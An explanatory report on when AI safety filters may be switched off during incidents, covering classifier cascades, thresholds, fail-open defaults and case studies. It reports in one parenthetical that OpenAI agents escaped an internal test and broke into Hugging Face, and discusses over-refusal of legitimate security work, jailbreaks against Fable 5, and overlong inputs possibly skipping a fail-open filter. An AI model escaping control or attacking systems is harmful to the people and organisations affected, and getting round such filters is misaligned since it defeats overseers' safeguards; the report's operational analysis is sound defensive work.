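# Temporarily disabling AI safety filters during incidents: when it is justified and how to limit its duration and scope

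## What is an AI safety filter, and what counts as switching it off?

An AI safety filter is an automated check, separate from the main AI model, that blocks, reroutes or flags harmful requests and answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies that offer large language models online use these filters to keep people from getting help with, for example, malware or biological weapons. The core of a filter is a safety classifier, usually a smaller AI model, that reads text and scores how likely it is to be harmful.

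Filters of this kind are fairly new as a main line of defence. In May 2025, Anthropic added real-time classifiers to Claude Opus 4 to guard against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Until then, its models had run under baseline protections such as training to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers make mistakes, and they sometimes break. During an outage, a wave of wrongful blocking or a cyberattack, operators may want to turn a filter off temporarily, and someone has to decide whether the benefit justifies the gap in protection.

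### The path of one request

Suppose that a security analyst copies a suspicious script from a hacked server into a chatbot and asks what the script does.

An input classifier checks each request before the main model starts responding. Because it runs on every request, developers often split the work to save compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a two-stage version at Anthropic in which a light classifier screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a heavier, more accurate one. Their final design starts with a probe, a tiny classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes internally, so the first check adds almost no compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes a similar cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides the clear cases, which score above the upper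 threshold or below the lower one, and only the requests in between go to a classifier that needs more compute.

If the script gets through, the main model may still decline to answer. Developers train this behaviour into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. The behaviour varies between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

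An output classifier checks the answer a few words at a time as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues merged the input and output checks into one "exchange classifier" because some answers look harmless until one reads them alongside the question.

Slower layers act after the answer has been sent. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, offline monitoring measures how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers the classifiers, and authorised Microsoft employees may then read the flagged text. The last layer is account enforcement. OpenAI, for example, may temporarily revoke a customer's access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes a set threshold.

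An operator, meaning whoever runs the service, can remove some of these layers much faster than others. A classifier runs separately from the model, and the operator configures how the service responds to its score. On Azure, according to Microsoft's documentation, a filter configuration is a policy object that a customer attaches to a model by setting a single property. An administrator can change that property in minutes. OpenAI has an internal filter model that works from a written policy, which the company can change in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

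Nobody can switch off a model's trained refusals. To weaken them, the developer has to retrain the model or replace it. The provider can quickly stop offline monitoring and account enforcement, but neither filters individual requests or answers, so stopping them would help only people whose accounts the provider has restricted.

Models differ in how much of their protection depends on the removable part, and it can be a lot. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and provided Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. An operator who switched off Fable 5's cyber classifiers would probably be giving the public something close to Mythos 5, except for whatever the remaining layers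 still blocked.

### What a block does

What the analyst sees after a block depends on the provider. On Azure, a flagged prompt fails with an HTTP 400 error (the standard code for a bad request), according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If the filter flags the answer partway through, the text stops, and a field in the response gives the content filter as the reason.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a successful response marked "refusal". The block can come before any text or partway through it, and the document tells developers to discard partial text. The model's own refusals carry the same mark, but a separate category field shows which classifier, if any, blocked the request, according to an Anthropic billing guide. In an emergency, switching off a classifier won't help with a request that the model itself declined.

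The provider can also send a blocked request to a less capable model, called a fallback model, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026. Classifiers reroute traffic that looks like a cyberattack to the older GPT-5.2.

If the fallback model is overloaded or has hit its rate limit, Anthropic returns the refusal instead of rerouting the request, so during a surge of blocking, users may get no answer rather than a slightly worse one. Anthropic also keeps a rerouted conversation on the fallback model for about an hour, so some users might still get the weaker model for a while after an operator loosens the filter.

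### False positives, missed harm and the threshold

A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the filter treats as harmful. A false negative, or missed harm, is a harmful text that the filter lets through. The classifier gives each text a score, and the filter blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

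A hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each request from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 20 |
| Filter off | 0 | 100 |

In a made-up example, raising the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lets through 3,200 more harmless requests and 18 more harmful ones, or about 178 harmless requests for each harmful one. Going from 0.9 to no filter lets through only 400 more harmless requests and 80 more harmful ones, or 5 for each harmful one. The same pattern holds for any classifier with good scores. Harmful texts cluster at the top of the scale, so the last step to "off" lets through the most harmful requests for each harmless one.

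Real rates are of a similar size. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic and their new one 0.05%, or 3,800 and 500 requests per million. (These figures count every refusal or flag, including the correct ones.) In several tests, they chose a tolerable rate, 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that the classifier would flag that share. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% came from a better system, not a more lenient threshold. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, but building one takes time, so during an incident the operator mostly has the threshold and cruder settings to work with.

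Some false positives are intentional. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, a band it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive security research team at IBM, complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post. Our analyst could well run into the same problem. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware among the benign uses it does not intend to block, but accepts that some such requests will still fall into the margin.

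Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of where filters wrongly block requests. As of September 2026, in biology and two other categories, Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output, because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for such refusals in the cyber category, which suggests that wrongful blocks are more common there, where people need help during an attack.

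### Degrees of switching off

"Switching off the filter" covers several different changes. Microsoft's configuration options for Azure make a good concrete case, since the company publishes them and attaches different permissions to them. Its filter sorts content into four harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The settings that Microsoft listed in late 2025 were these:

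| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | Everything graded above "safe" | Any customer |
| Medium, high | Medium and high severity | Any customer |
| High | High severity only | Any customer |
| No filters | Nothing | Approved customers |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but labels come back with the response | Approved customers |

The mildest change is to raise the threshold, which means moving from the top row of the table towards the third. The 0-to-1 score in the invented example estimates how likely content is to be harmful, and although Azure's threshold is based on how bad the content is, the trade-off is the same. Customers can set separate thresholds for prompts and answers, so an operator could loosen the check on prompts and keep the strict check on answers.

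An operator can also turn off the filter for one harm category. A newsroom whose war reporting keeps triggering the violence filter could turn off that filter and leave the other three on. Microsoft calls this setting "Off", and the service then neither blocks nor flags content in that category.

An exemption lets a vetted user or group work without a given filter, which stays on for everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is one example.

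In annotate-only mode, the classifier still labels each text but blocks nothing. Users get the same answers as they would with the filter fully removed, including harmful ones, but the operator keeps a record of what went through. That record may also matter to the slower layers of protection. Azure's abuse monitoring depends on how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, so if the same classifiers supply those counts, full removal would weaken the monitoring too.

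In December 2025, Microsoft let all customers adjust the severity thresholds, but only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. A company without approval therefore could not use the options in the bottom two rows of the table, even if an emergency justified it.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, add a further complication. Microsoft's preview version of Azure filtering for agents has no annotate-only option, and an agent's own filter settings completely override those of the underlying model. Loosening the model's filter, or tightening it again afterwards, therefore changes nothing for an agent with its own settings.

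### Bypass, failure, policy change and evasion

An incident is an unplanned event that disrupts a service or threatens harm and needs a faster response than ordinary procedures allow. The incident commander has authority over that response while it lasts. A bypass, as process plant engineers use the word, is a deliberate, temporary suspension of a safety function while the system it protects keeps running. Any of the degrees above can be a bypass if someone chooses it for the length of an incident and intends to reverse it.

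Taking the whole service down is not a bypass, because it leaves no unfiltered model running. For example, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company suspended both models for all users.

A filter can also stop working without anyone deciding to switch it off. It fails open if requests then pass unchecked, as they do on Azure, and fails closed if the service then refuses them. The operator chose between the two when designing the system, perhaps years earlier, and may find out only later which requests went through. Someone starts a bypass deliberately and at a known time, which makes it possible to attach conditions to it.

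A permanent policy change is also deliberate, but it has no planned end. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a fallback model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught the dangerous material. Many more requests now get through, and the company intends the filter to work this way. A bypass that nobody gets round to ending has a similar effect on users, but without any of that preparation.

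Users evade a filter through jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model's safeguards fail to stop them. This happens while the filter is on and against the operator's wishes. Anthropic notes that "bypass" is sometimes used as a synonym for "jailbreak", but an operator ends a bypass by restoring a setting, whereas a jailbreak calls for a better filter. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

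## Why would anyone want a filter off during an emergency?

People usually want a filter off either because it is blocking the people handling an emergency, such as security staff who need help reading an attacker's code, or because it is wrongly blocking so many ordinary users that the blocking has itself become the incident.

When a filter locks out incident responders, it affects few people, but each hour may do them a lot of harm, and they have no control over the filter. Hugging Face described such a lockout during a cyberattack in 2026. A wave of wrongful blocking affects many people, but most of them lose only a little time or get a somewhat worse answer, and the company that receives their complaints can change the filter. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran into this kind of blocking the same year.

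### The lockout at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure and obtained several internal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what followed from the responders' perspective.

The responders had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. They needed to reconstruct the order of events, find traces that would reveal the same attacker elsewhere, and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. They also had to separate real damage from the decoy activity the attacker had mixed in. The credential work was urgent because a stolen credential keeps working until someone cancels it.

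They used analysis agents built on large language models for the job, starting with commercial frontier models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, including commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control the hacked machines. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, meaning that anyone can download it and run it without a provider. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines and reports finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, also never left the company's systems.

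The responders could not turn off the providers' filters, so they switched to a different model, and the filters stayed on for everyone else. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

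Switching off a filter might not have solved the problem. Hugging Face blames "guardrails" without saying whether a separate classifier blocked the requests or the models themselves refused them. Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, describes the model as refusing. If that is right, switching off the classifiers would not have helped.

Switching a filter off for all users could also have helped the attacker. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether the attacking agents ran on an open-weight model or on a hosted one that someone had jailbroken. Had they been using a hosted model, its provider would have removed the same restrictions from the attacker as from the responders. (OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models, which had escaped from an internal test with reduced safeguards.)

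### The complaint about lost time

Many security professionals took the episode as proof of a problem they already had. When a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand while the attacker loses no time, which Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account ...". Flagging is a risk because a responder who keeps submitting attack code looks a lot like a persistent attacker, and account enforcement could cut off their access to the model altogether.

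Judging by Hugging Face's figures, a team with no usable model might need days for work that takes a team with one hours. The figures don't measure how much time Hugging Face itself lost, because it had a substitute. Cisco Talos asserts that the change of model delayed the response but gives no figure, and Hugging Face's own account mentions no delay. Both Cisco, which sells security products, and Delangue, whose business depends on open models, have a commercial interest in the argument.

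Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to cope because it works with open-weight models every day. Cisco Talos is probably right that most organisations don't have the expertise to replace a model at short notice, and buying the hardware can take months. A hospital or a small software company in the same position might have had to read the log by hand.

Critics also argue that filters on hosted models achieve little, because attackers can use other models. Forlini reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote after the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 self-described "guardrail-free" models on Hugging Face, with 22 million downloads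 in 30 days. SecureWorld cautions that ThreatDown has a commercial interest in such findings.

Some of Anthropic's own tests support Sacks's point. With the technique that Amazon's researchers found in June, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code exploiting one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. For those tasks, blocking the technique denied an attacker very little.

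But this argument only covers tasks that unfiltered models can do equally well. Switching off Fable 5's cyber filter so that someone can read a log could also give everyone else something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

Open models also weaken the case for an emergency bypass. If GLM-5.2 is good enough for the attacker, it is probably good enough for many of the responder's tasks, and a responder who has set it up in advance doesn't need the hosted model's filter turned off. Cisco Talos proposes that organisations run a model on their own hardware, rent capacity from a provider that adds no filter, share a model with others in their industry, or install a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model they control. None of its remedies requires a provider to remove a filter for the public.

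### Why can't the filter just believe the responder?

Hugging Face noted that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". This makes it difficult to meet the simplest request a responder could make, which is for the filter to recognise them and let them through.

After asking what the suspicious script does, the analyst from the previous section might ask which weakness it exploits and why it failed on one of the machines. An attacker whose script had just failed would ask the same questions. A classifier that reads only the text has to give both requests the same score.

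The analyst could say that they are responding to an incident, but an attacker can say the same. Suppose that 1,000 requests contain working exploit code, 900 from defenders and 100 from attackers, and that the filter lets through anyone who claims to be a responder. Once attackers learn this, everyone makes the claim, and all 100 attackers get through. The claim then provides no evidence about which group someone belongs to, because both groups are equally likely to make it (a likelihood ratio of 1).

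Similar disguises are a known problem in other fields. Anthropic says its biology filter is strict partly because sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. An emergency gives an attacker an even better cover story because it also gives a reason to skip the usual checks.

Information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or an employer who vouches for the user, can separate the two. According to SecureWorld, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, thinks no frontier provider offers incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. That seems too strong, since OpenAI had been running its Trusted Access for Cyber programme since at least February 2026. But a programme that people have to join in advance is of limited use to a company already under attack. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only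 after the incident.

### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex users

When a filter wrongly blocks many users, the pressure to turn it off falls on the provider instead. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and it came with the rerouting to GPT-5.2 described earlier. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the new checks might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated the system.

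On 12 February, a developer who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The developer turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, according to their Hacker News thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Others complained on OpenAI's developer forum, where one user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of using false cybersecurity triggers to take back access that people already had.

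Two design choices made the errors worse for users. OpenAI checked whole accounts as well as single requests, so a mistaken flag could move all of someone's work to the weaker model, including work unrelated to security. Some products also didn't tell users about the change. OpenAI said in its guidance that the newest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice and that its other products would do so within days. Until then, people had to work out for themselves why the answers had got worse.

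The number of people affected is uncertain. OpenAI wrote that it expected the checks to touch "a very small portion of traffic", but this was a forecast, and even a small share of a large service's traffic can include many people. Forum complaints don't establish the number either, since people who noticed nothing had no reason to post.

OpenAI's published remedies all left the classifiers running. Users could verify their identity to get GPT-5.3-Codex back and report mistakes through a feedback command, and they would soon be able to see when they had been rerouted. OpenAI also planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases, which would limit the damage from each error without making the classifier more lenient. However, a later comment in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* appears to describe a user being rerouted again after verifying.

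The fallback model probably made it easier for OpenAI to leave the filter on, because rerouted users could keep working. However, they got slower responses, weaker coding and stricter refusals of security work, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about OpenAI's coding tools.

False flags continued after February. Vaughan collected user reports from the tool's public issue tracker, where the triggers included login code, code that reads network protocols, and an entry for a machine-learning competition. In April, the filter flagged someone who was reorganising a user interface on their own project, and OpenAI's staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. These reports don't show how common the errors were.

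By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had given users more of a choice. Its help page describes a message that appears when a request needs extra safety checks, which can take time. The user can wait if the problem is hard, or retry with a faster but less capable model if they are in a hurry.

### When an update causes the blocking

According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), an update to OpenAI's coding tool on 9 July 2026 changed the instructions of a safety check called Guardian. The check then wrongly classified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data.

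A fault of this kind may have a simpler remedy than switching the filter off. If an update caused the problem, the operator can often restore the previous version. Consider the invented service from the previous section, whose stricter setting blocks 3,600 harmless requests a day and misses 2 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose a bad update raises the wrongful blocks to 36,000 a day without changing how many harmful requests the filter catches. Restoring the previous version would bring wrongful blocks back to 3,600 a day, and the filter would still catch 98 of the 100 harmful requests.

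| Response | Harmless requests freed per day | Extra harmful requests let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | 32,400 | 0 |
| Switch the filter off | 36,000 | 98 |

Restoring the old version frees 90% of the wrongly blocked requests and lets through no extra harmful ones, so the operator only has a reason to switch the filter off while the restoration is in progress. If that takes an hour, switching the filter off frees about 1,500 harmless requests and lets through about 4 harmful ones, assuming that harmful requests arrive at a steady rate and that no attacker notices. If it takes ten minutes, switching the filter off gains very little.

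Operators are more tempted to turn a filter off when they have no good earlier version to restore. A new classifier for a new model has no earlier version, and improving it takes far longer than turning it off. GPT-5.3-Codex was in roughly this position in February, as was Claude Fable 5 in June.

### Fable 5 and the errors Anthropic expected

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the enlarged safety margin described earlier. The margin catches borderline requests and, according to Anthropic, also limits what a user can do with a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only slightly past the filter. With a wide margin, the requests that get through this way are probably harmless and not the ones Anthropic most wants to block. Raising the threshold gives up part of that margin first, whereas switching the filter off also removes the block on clearly dangerous requests.

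Anthropic was stricter still in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The company did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate those tasks from ordinary biology, and waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

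Because of that choice, someone with an everyday question about a symptom or a lab result could end up with the weaker model, even though the question posed no danger.

Anthropic responded by replacing the biology classifier rather than switching it off. The replacement came on 7 August, 59 days after launch, and the model had been offline for nearly three weeks of that time because of the export-control order. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks comes from Anthropic's own testing and is a relative figure, so we can't use it to work out how many people the original filter affected. The new classifier still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic plans to serve them through trusted access instead of loosening the filter for everyone.

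In cyber, by contrast, Anthropic made its filter stricter over the same summer, after the Amazon report. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The announcement contains no equivalent procedure for a filter that blocks too much.

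That imbalance makes sense if missed harm could be catastrophic and a wrongful block is merely frustrating, which is roughly how Anthropic described the trade-off in biology. It makes less sense for a responder in the middle of an attack. The harm from a wrongful block depends on who is blocked and when, so a threshold that Anthropic chose for ordinary conditions may be wrong for that responder.

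Even so, a large number of complaints is not by itself an emergency. Complaints about Fable 5's biology filter mostly described a drawback that Anthropic had already accepted. Flags on routine interface work or ordinary code uploads are better evidence that something has gone wrong, because the filter was never meant to catch that activity.

### Has any developer switched a filter off to end an incident?

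There appears to be no public account of a leading AI developer switching off a production safety filter to end an incident. A notice on OpenAI's status page describes a fairly similar case. After users reported that their Codex allowances were running out too quickly, OpenAI found that its systems for preventing abuse and fraud were wrongly limiting some accounts. It later marked the problem as resolved, without saying whether it had switched those systems off, adjusted them or corrected the accounts by hand. Those systems also limited how much people could use the service, rather than filtering harmful content.

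The lack of a public case is weak evidence that developers rarely switch off filters to restore service. They sometimes publish how they ended an incident. OpenAI (2026), for example, reported that it responded to an outage of about 105 minutes on 10 February by turning away some of the load, moving capacity between systems and starting up more of it. If switching off filters were routine, we would expect it to appear in some of these write-ups.

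But a developer that switched off a filter would have a strong reason not to announce it, at least while the filter was off, because the announcement would attract the people the filter was meant to stop. Users wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. The developer on Hacker News looked for an explanation because the service had got worse, whereas someone whose request goes through because a filter is off sees an ordinary answer and has nothing to complain about. Public reports therefore over-represent filters that block too much, and a short, unannounced bypass could easily leave no public trace.

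## When the filter itself breaks, should requests pass or stop?

When a filter breaks, code that a developer wrote long before the incident usually determines whether requests pass (fail open) or stop (fail closed). If the filter breaks overnight, the service may run unprotected or stay down for hours before anyone with authority wakes up.

### What AI services do by default

Azure's content filter fails open. According to Microsoft, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has status code 200, the standard code for success, and the model's text ends in the normal way. The only sign of the failure is an error object inside the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft's documentation still described this behaviour in April 2026. A June 2026 overview of its guardrails doesn't cover filter failures.

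What happens when Google's filter, Model Armor, fails depends on the product. Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where companies run Google's models, skips the filter and continues processing the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. Discovery Engine, which developers use to build search tools and assistants, lets customers choose what happens and rejects the request by default, according to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*.

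Many companies also use a gateway, software that forwards requests from their application to the model and can call filters from several vendors. The makers of gateways and filter libraries disagree about the right default, judging by documentation from MuleSoft, Fiddler, Mend and Penserai and two guides from the gateway maker LiteLLM (*Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and one on a filter called PromptGuard).

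| Filter, and the software that calls it | Default when the check fails |
|---|---|
| Azure content filter | Passes |
| Model Armor, on Google's Agent Platform | Passes |
| Model Armor, in Google's Discovery Engine | Refuses |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, through MuleSoft | Refuses |
| Gray Swan Cygnal, through LiteLLM | Passes and logs the failure |
| PromptGuard, through LiteLLM | Refuses |
| Fiddler, through LiteLLM | Refuses if Fiddler is unreachable, passes if a check inside Fiddler fails |
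| Mend's guardrail library | Passes |
| Penserai's guardrail | Refuses |

A company could run two filters in the same LiteLLM gateway, one that fails open and one that fails closed, without having chosen either behavior.

Penserai's reason for refusing requests by default is that operators who turn on a guardrail would expect the software to block anything it couldn't check. The argument for letting requests pass is that a fault in the filter then can't take the whole service down. API7, which makes another gateway, leaves the decision to the customer and recommends refusing when strict enforcement matters more than availability.

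A filter can also fail by being slow. MuleSoft's gateway waits five seconds for an answer by default, and customers can set the limit anywhere from one second to thirty. If the filter fails open, a short limit keeps the service fast but lets more requests through unchecked when traffic is heavy. That traffic may come from an attack, so the filter could check a smaller share of requests when the operator needs it most.

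### What an application has to check

Suppose a school runs a tutoring application on Azure and wants to know whether the filter checked each answer. The application can't rely on the status code, because Azure returns 200 whether or not the filter ran. It has to check the response for the error object, as Microsoft recommends.

An application that checks for the error can still miss it, because Microsoft has spelled the field's name two ways. The April 2026 documentation calls it "content_filter_results", while a version from November 2025 calls it "content_filter_result", without the final "s". In Microsoft's examples, a response with no problems doesn't contain the field at all, so an application that looks for the wrong spelling will find nothing and treat every unfiltered answer as clean. It is safer to look for both.

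Once the application finds an error, it can retry, send the text to another filter or refuse to show it. This lets the school make its application fail closed even though Azure fails open. But if the application shows text as the model writes it, a student may have read half the answer before the error arrives. To prevent that, the application has to hold the text until the check is complete, which makes it feel slower.

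If an application refuses requests whenever its filter returns an error, a persistent fault in the filter would stop it from working entirely. In January 2025, henry_coding101 (2025), a developer on Microsoft's community forum, reported such a fault in a thread titled *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*. Another user replied that extremely long or complex inputs can make the filter fail. The reply isn't official and may be wrong, but if it is right, an attacker could get past a filter that fails open by sending a very long request.

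On Google's platform, customers have to turn on logging to see screening results. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, points out that a successful answer with no block signal doesn't prove that screening took place. It recommends counting skipped checks separately from checks that found no problem.

A filter can fail to run without producing an error. In December 2025, a customer's custom filter for a model on Azure worked in the trial interface but never triggered when an agent called the same model. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support site, attributed this to the way the older agent service applied filters. According to Fiddler, older versions of the LiteLLM gateway also accept certain failure settings without an error and then ignore some of them.

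The school therefore needs to test the filter as well as read its error messages. It could regularly send a harmless test prompt that the filter should block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. It could also cut off the filter in a test environment to see whether requests pass or stop, because reading the configuration file isn't enough to know which will happen.

### Exchange Server, January 2022

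Other software has dealt with broken checks for much longer. Microsoft Exchange Server, which organisations use to run their own email, passes messages through a malware scanner. When the scanner broke on 1 January 2022, mail got stuck in queues.

Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) explained that a version check on the scanner's signature file, which lists known malware, was crashing the scanner. According to the trade magazine Commercial Integrator (2022), the software tried to store the version as a signed 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The version number began with the year, so it passed that limit when "21" became "22", as in 2201010001.

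Administrators found a workaround before Microsoft responded. In *The FIP-FS Scan Process failed initialisation*, Wesselius (2022) told them to run a script that disabled malware scanning on all their Exchange servers, then restart the service that moves mail. Microsoft first acknowledged the problem at 11:48 a.m. Pacific time, according to the log in AskWoody's *Okay Microsoft this is not how to start off 2022* (2022). That was almost 20 hours after midnight UTC, when Wesselius thought the failures had begun.

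AskWoody recommended a different command, which bypassed the scanner instead of disabling it. Mail goes unscanned either way, but the choice affects how easily an administrator can restore protection. Microsoft's *Disable or bypass anti-malware scanning*, written for Exchange Server 2013, says that a bypassed scanner keeps receiving updates and a disabled one does not. An administrator re-enables a disabled scanner by running another script, which fetches any missing updates, and then restarting the mail service. The restart interrupts mail again, and the change can take up to ten minutes, according to Microsoft's *Procedures for antimalware protection in Exchange Server*.

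Microsoft's documentation suggests disabling the scanner if the organisation uses another anti-malware product, and bypassing it only while troubleshooting. An organisation that turned off the scanner lost little if it had a second one, but otherwise it was delivering unscanned mail.

For many of them, waiting would probably have been safer, because the queued mail was delayed but not lost. MPECS Inc.'s *Exchange Y2K22 Anti-Malware Services Safety Tweak, not Stopping Fix* advised administrators to raise the time limit for holding queued mail to four days if it was under three or four. The failure also fell on a Saturday and a public holiday, when most offices needed little email. An infected attachment can do damage as soon as someone opens it, and turning the scanner back on doesn't reverse that. A hospital that relied on email for urgent messages would have had a better reason to take the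 risk. There appears to be no public count of the organisations that switched off scanning or the infections that followed.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is a better argument for failing open. The check that broke enforced quotas, which limit how much of a service each customer may use, and had nothing to do with safety.

On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to a system called Service Control. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change containing blank fields spread to Google's regions worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle them and crashed repeatedly, according to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes. The software company GitLab, which relies on Google Cloud, had several services down or badly degraded for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

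If the quota check had failed open, some customers might have used more than their share for a few hours. Google could have measured the excess and billed for it later, though the extra use might have crowded out other customers. GitLab's users had no way to recover those three hours.

Google had a "red-button" for turning off the part of Service Control that contained the new check, according to a copy of its report on the status page of Ventrata, another company. But with a manual switch, staff must first find the fault and then use the switch, whereas code that fails open responds to the first error.

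A request to an AI model may pass through login, billing and quota checks as well as safety filters. The operator can choose, for each check, whether requests pass or stop when it breaks. A company that wants to stay online when its billing system breaks can let requests through without a billing check and still refuse requests when its biological weapons classifier is down.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

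About 20% of websites use Cloudflare's services, which include protection from attacks and unwanted bots. One of its tools scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and site owners can block requests based on that score. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that the tool depends on. The larger file exceeded a built-in limit and made the software fail (Cloudflare, 2025).

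The company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version returned error pages, so visitors couldn't reach the sites. The old version gave every request a score of zero, which led sites that used the score to block bots to turn away large numbers of real people. Sites that didn't use the score were unaffected. A broken classifier can therefore keep producing wrong scores instead of an error that a fail-open or fail-closed rule could catch, and the effect depends on the rules attached to those scores.

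Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. Good and bad versions of the file alternated every few minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing, and the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about failing open, because staff who can't tell a fault from an attack also can't tell whether someone is waiting for the protection to drop.

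The engineers restored an earlier version of the file. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and everything was working by 17:06.

Some customers redirected their visitors around Cloudflare so that their sites would load, rather than wait for it to recover. Aaron Turner, of the security research firm IANS Research, told Krebs on Security (2025) that several high-profile sites appeared to have done so for about eight hours. If his estimate is right, some of them stayed unprotected for more than two hours after Cloudflare fully recovered.

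Sites that left Cloudflare also lost the firewall that blocks common attacks on web applications, even though only bot detection had broken. Turner noted that an attacker could see the change in a site's public address records and might respond with a burst of new attacks. One company he was working with had a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to separate real attacks from noise. Krebs on Security doesn't report any confirmed break-in from those hours, but it lists questions that affected companies should ask afterwards.

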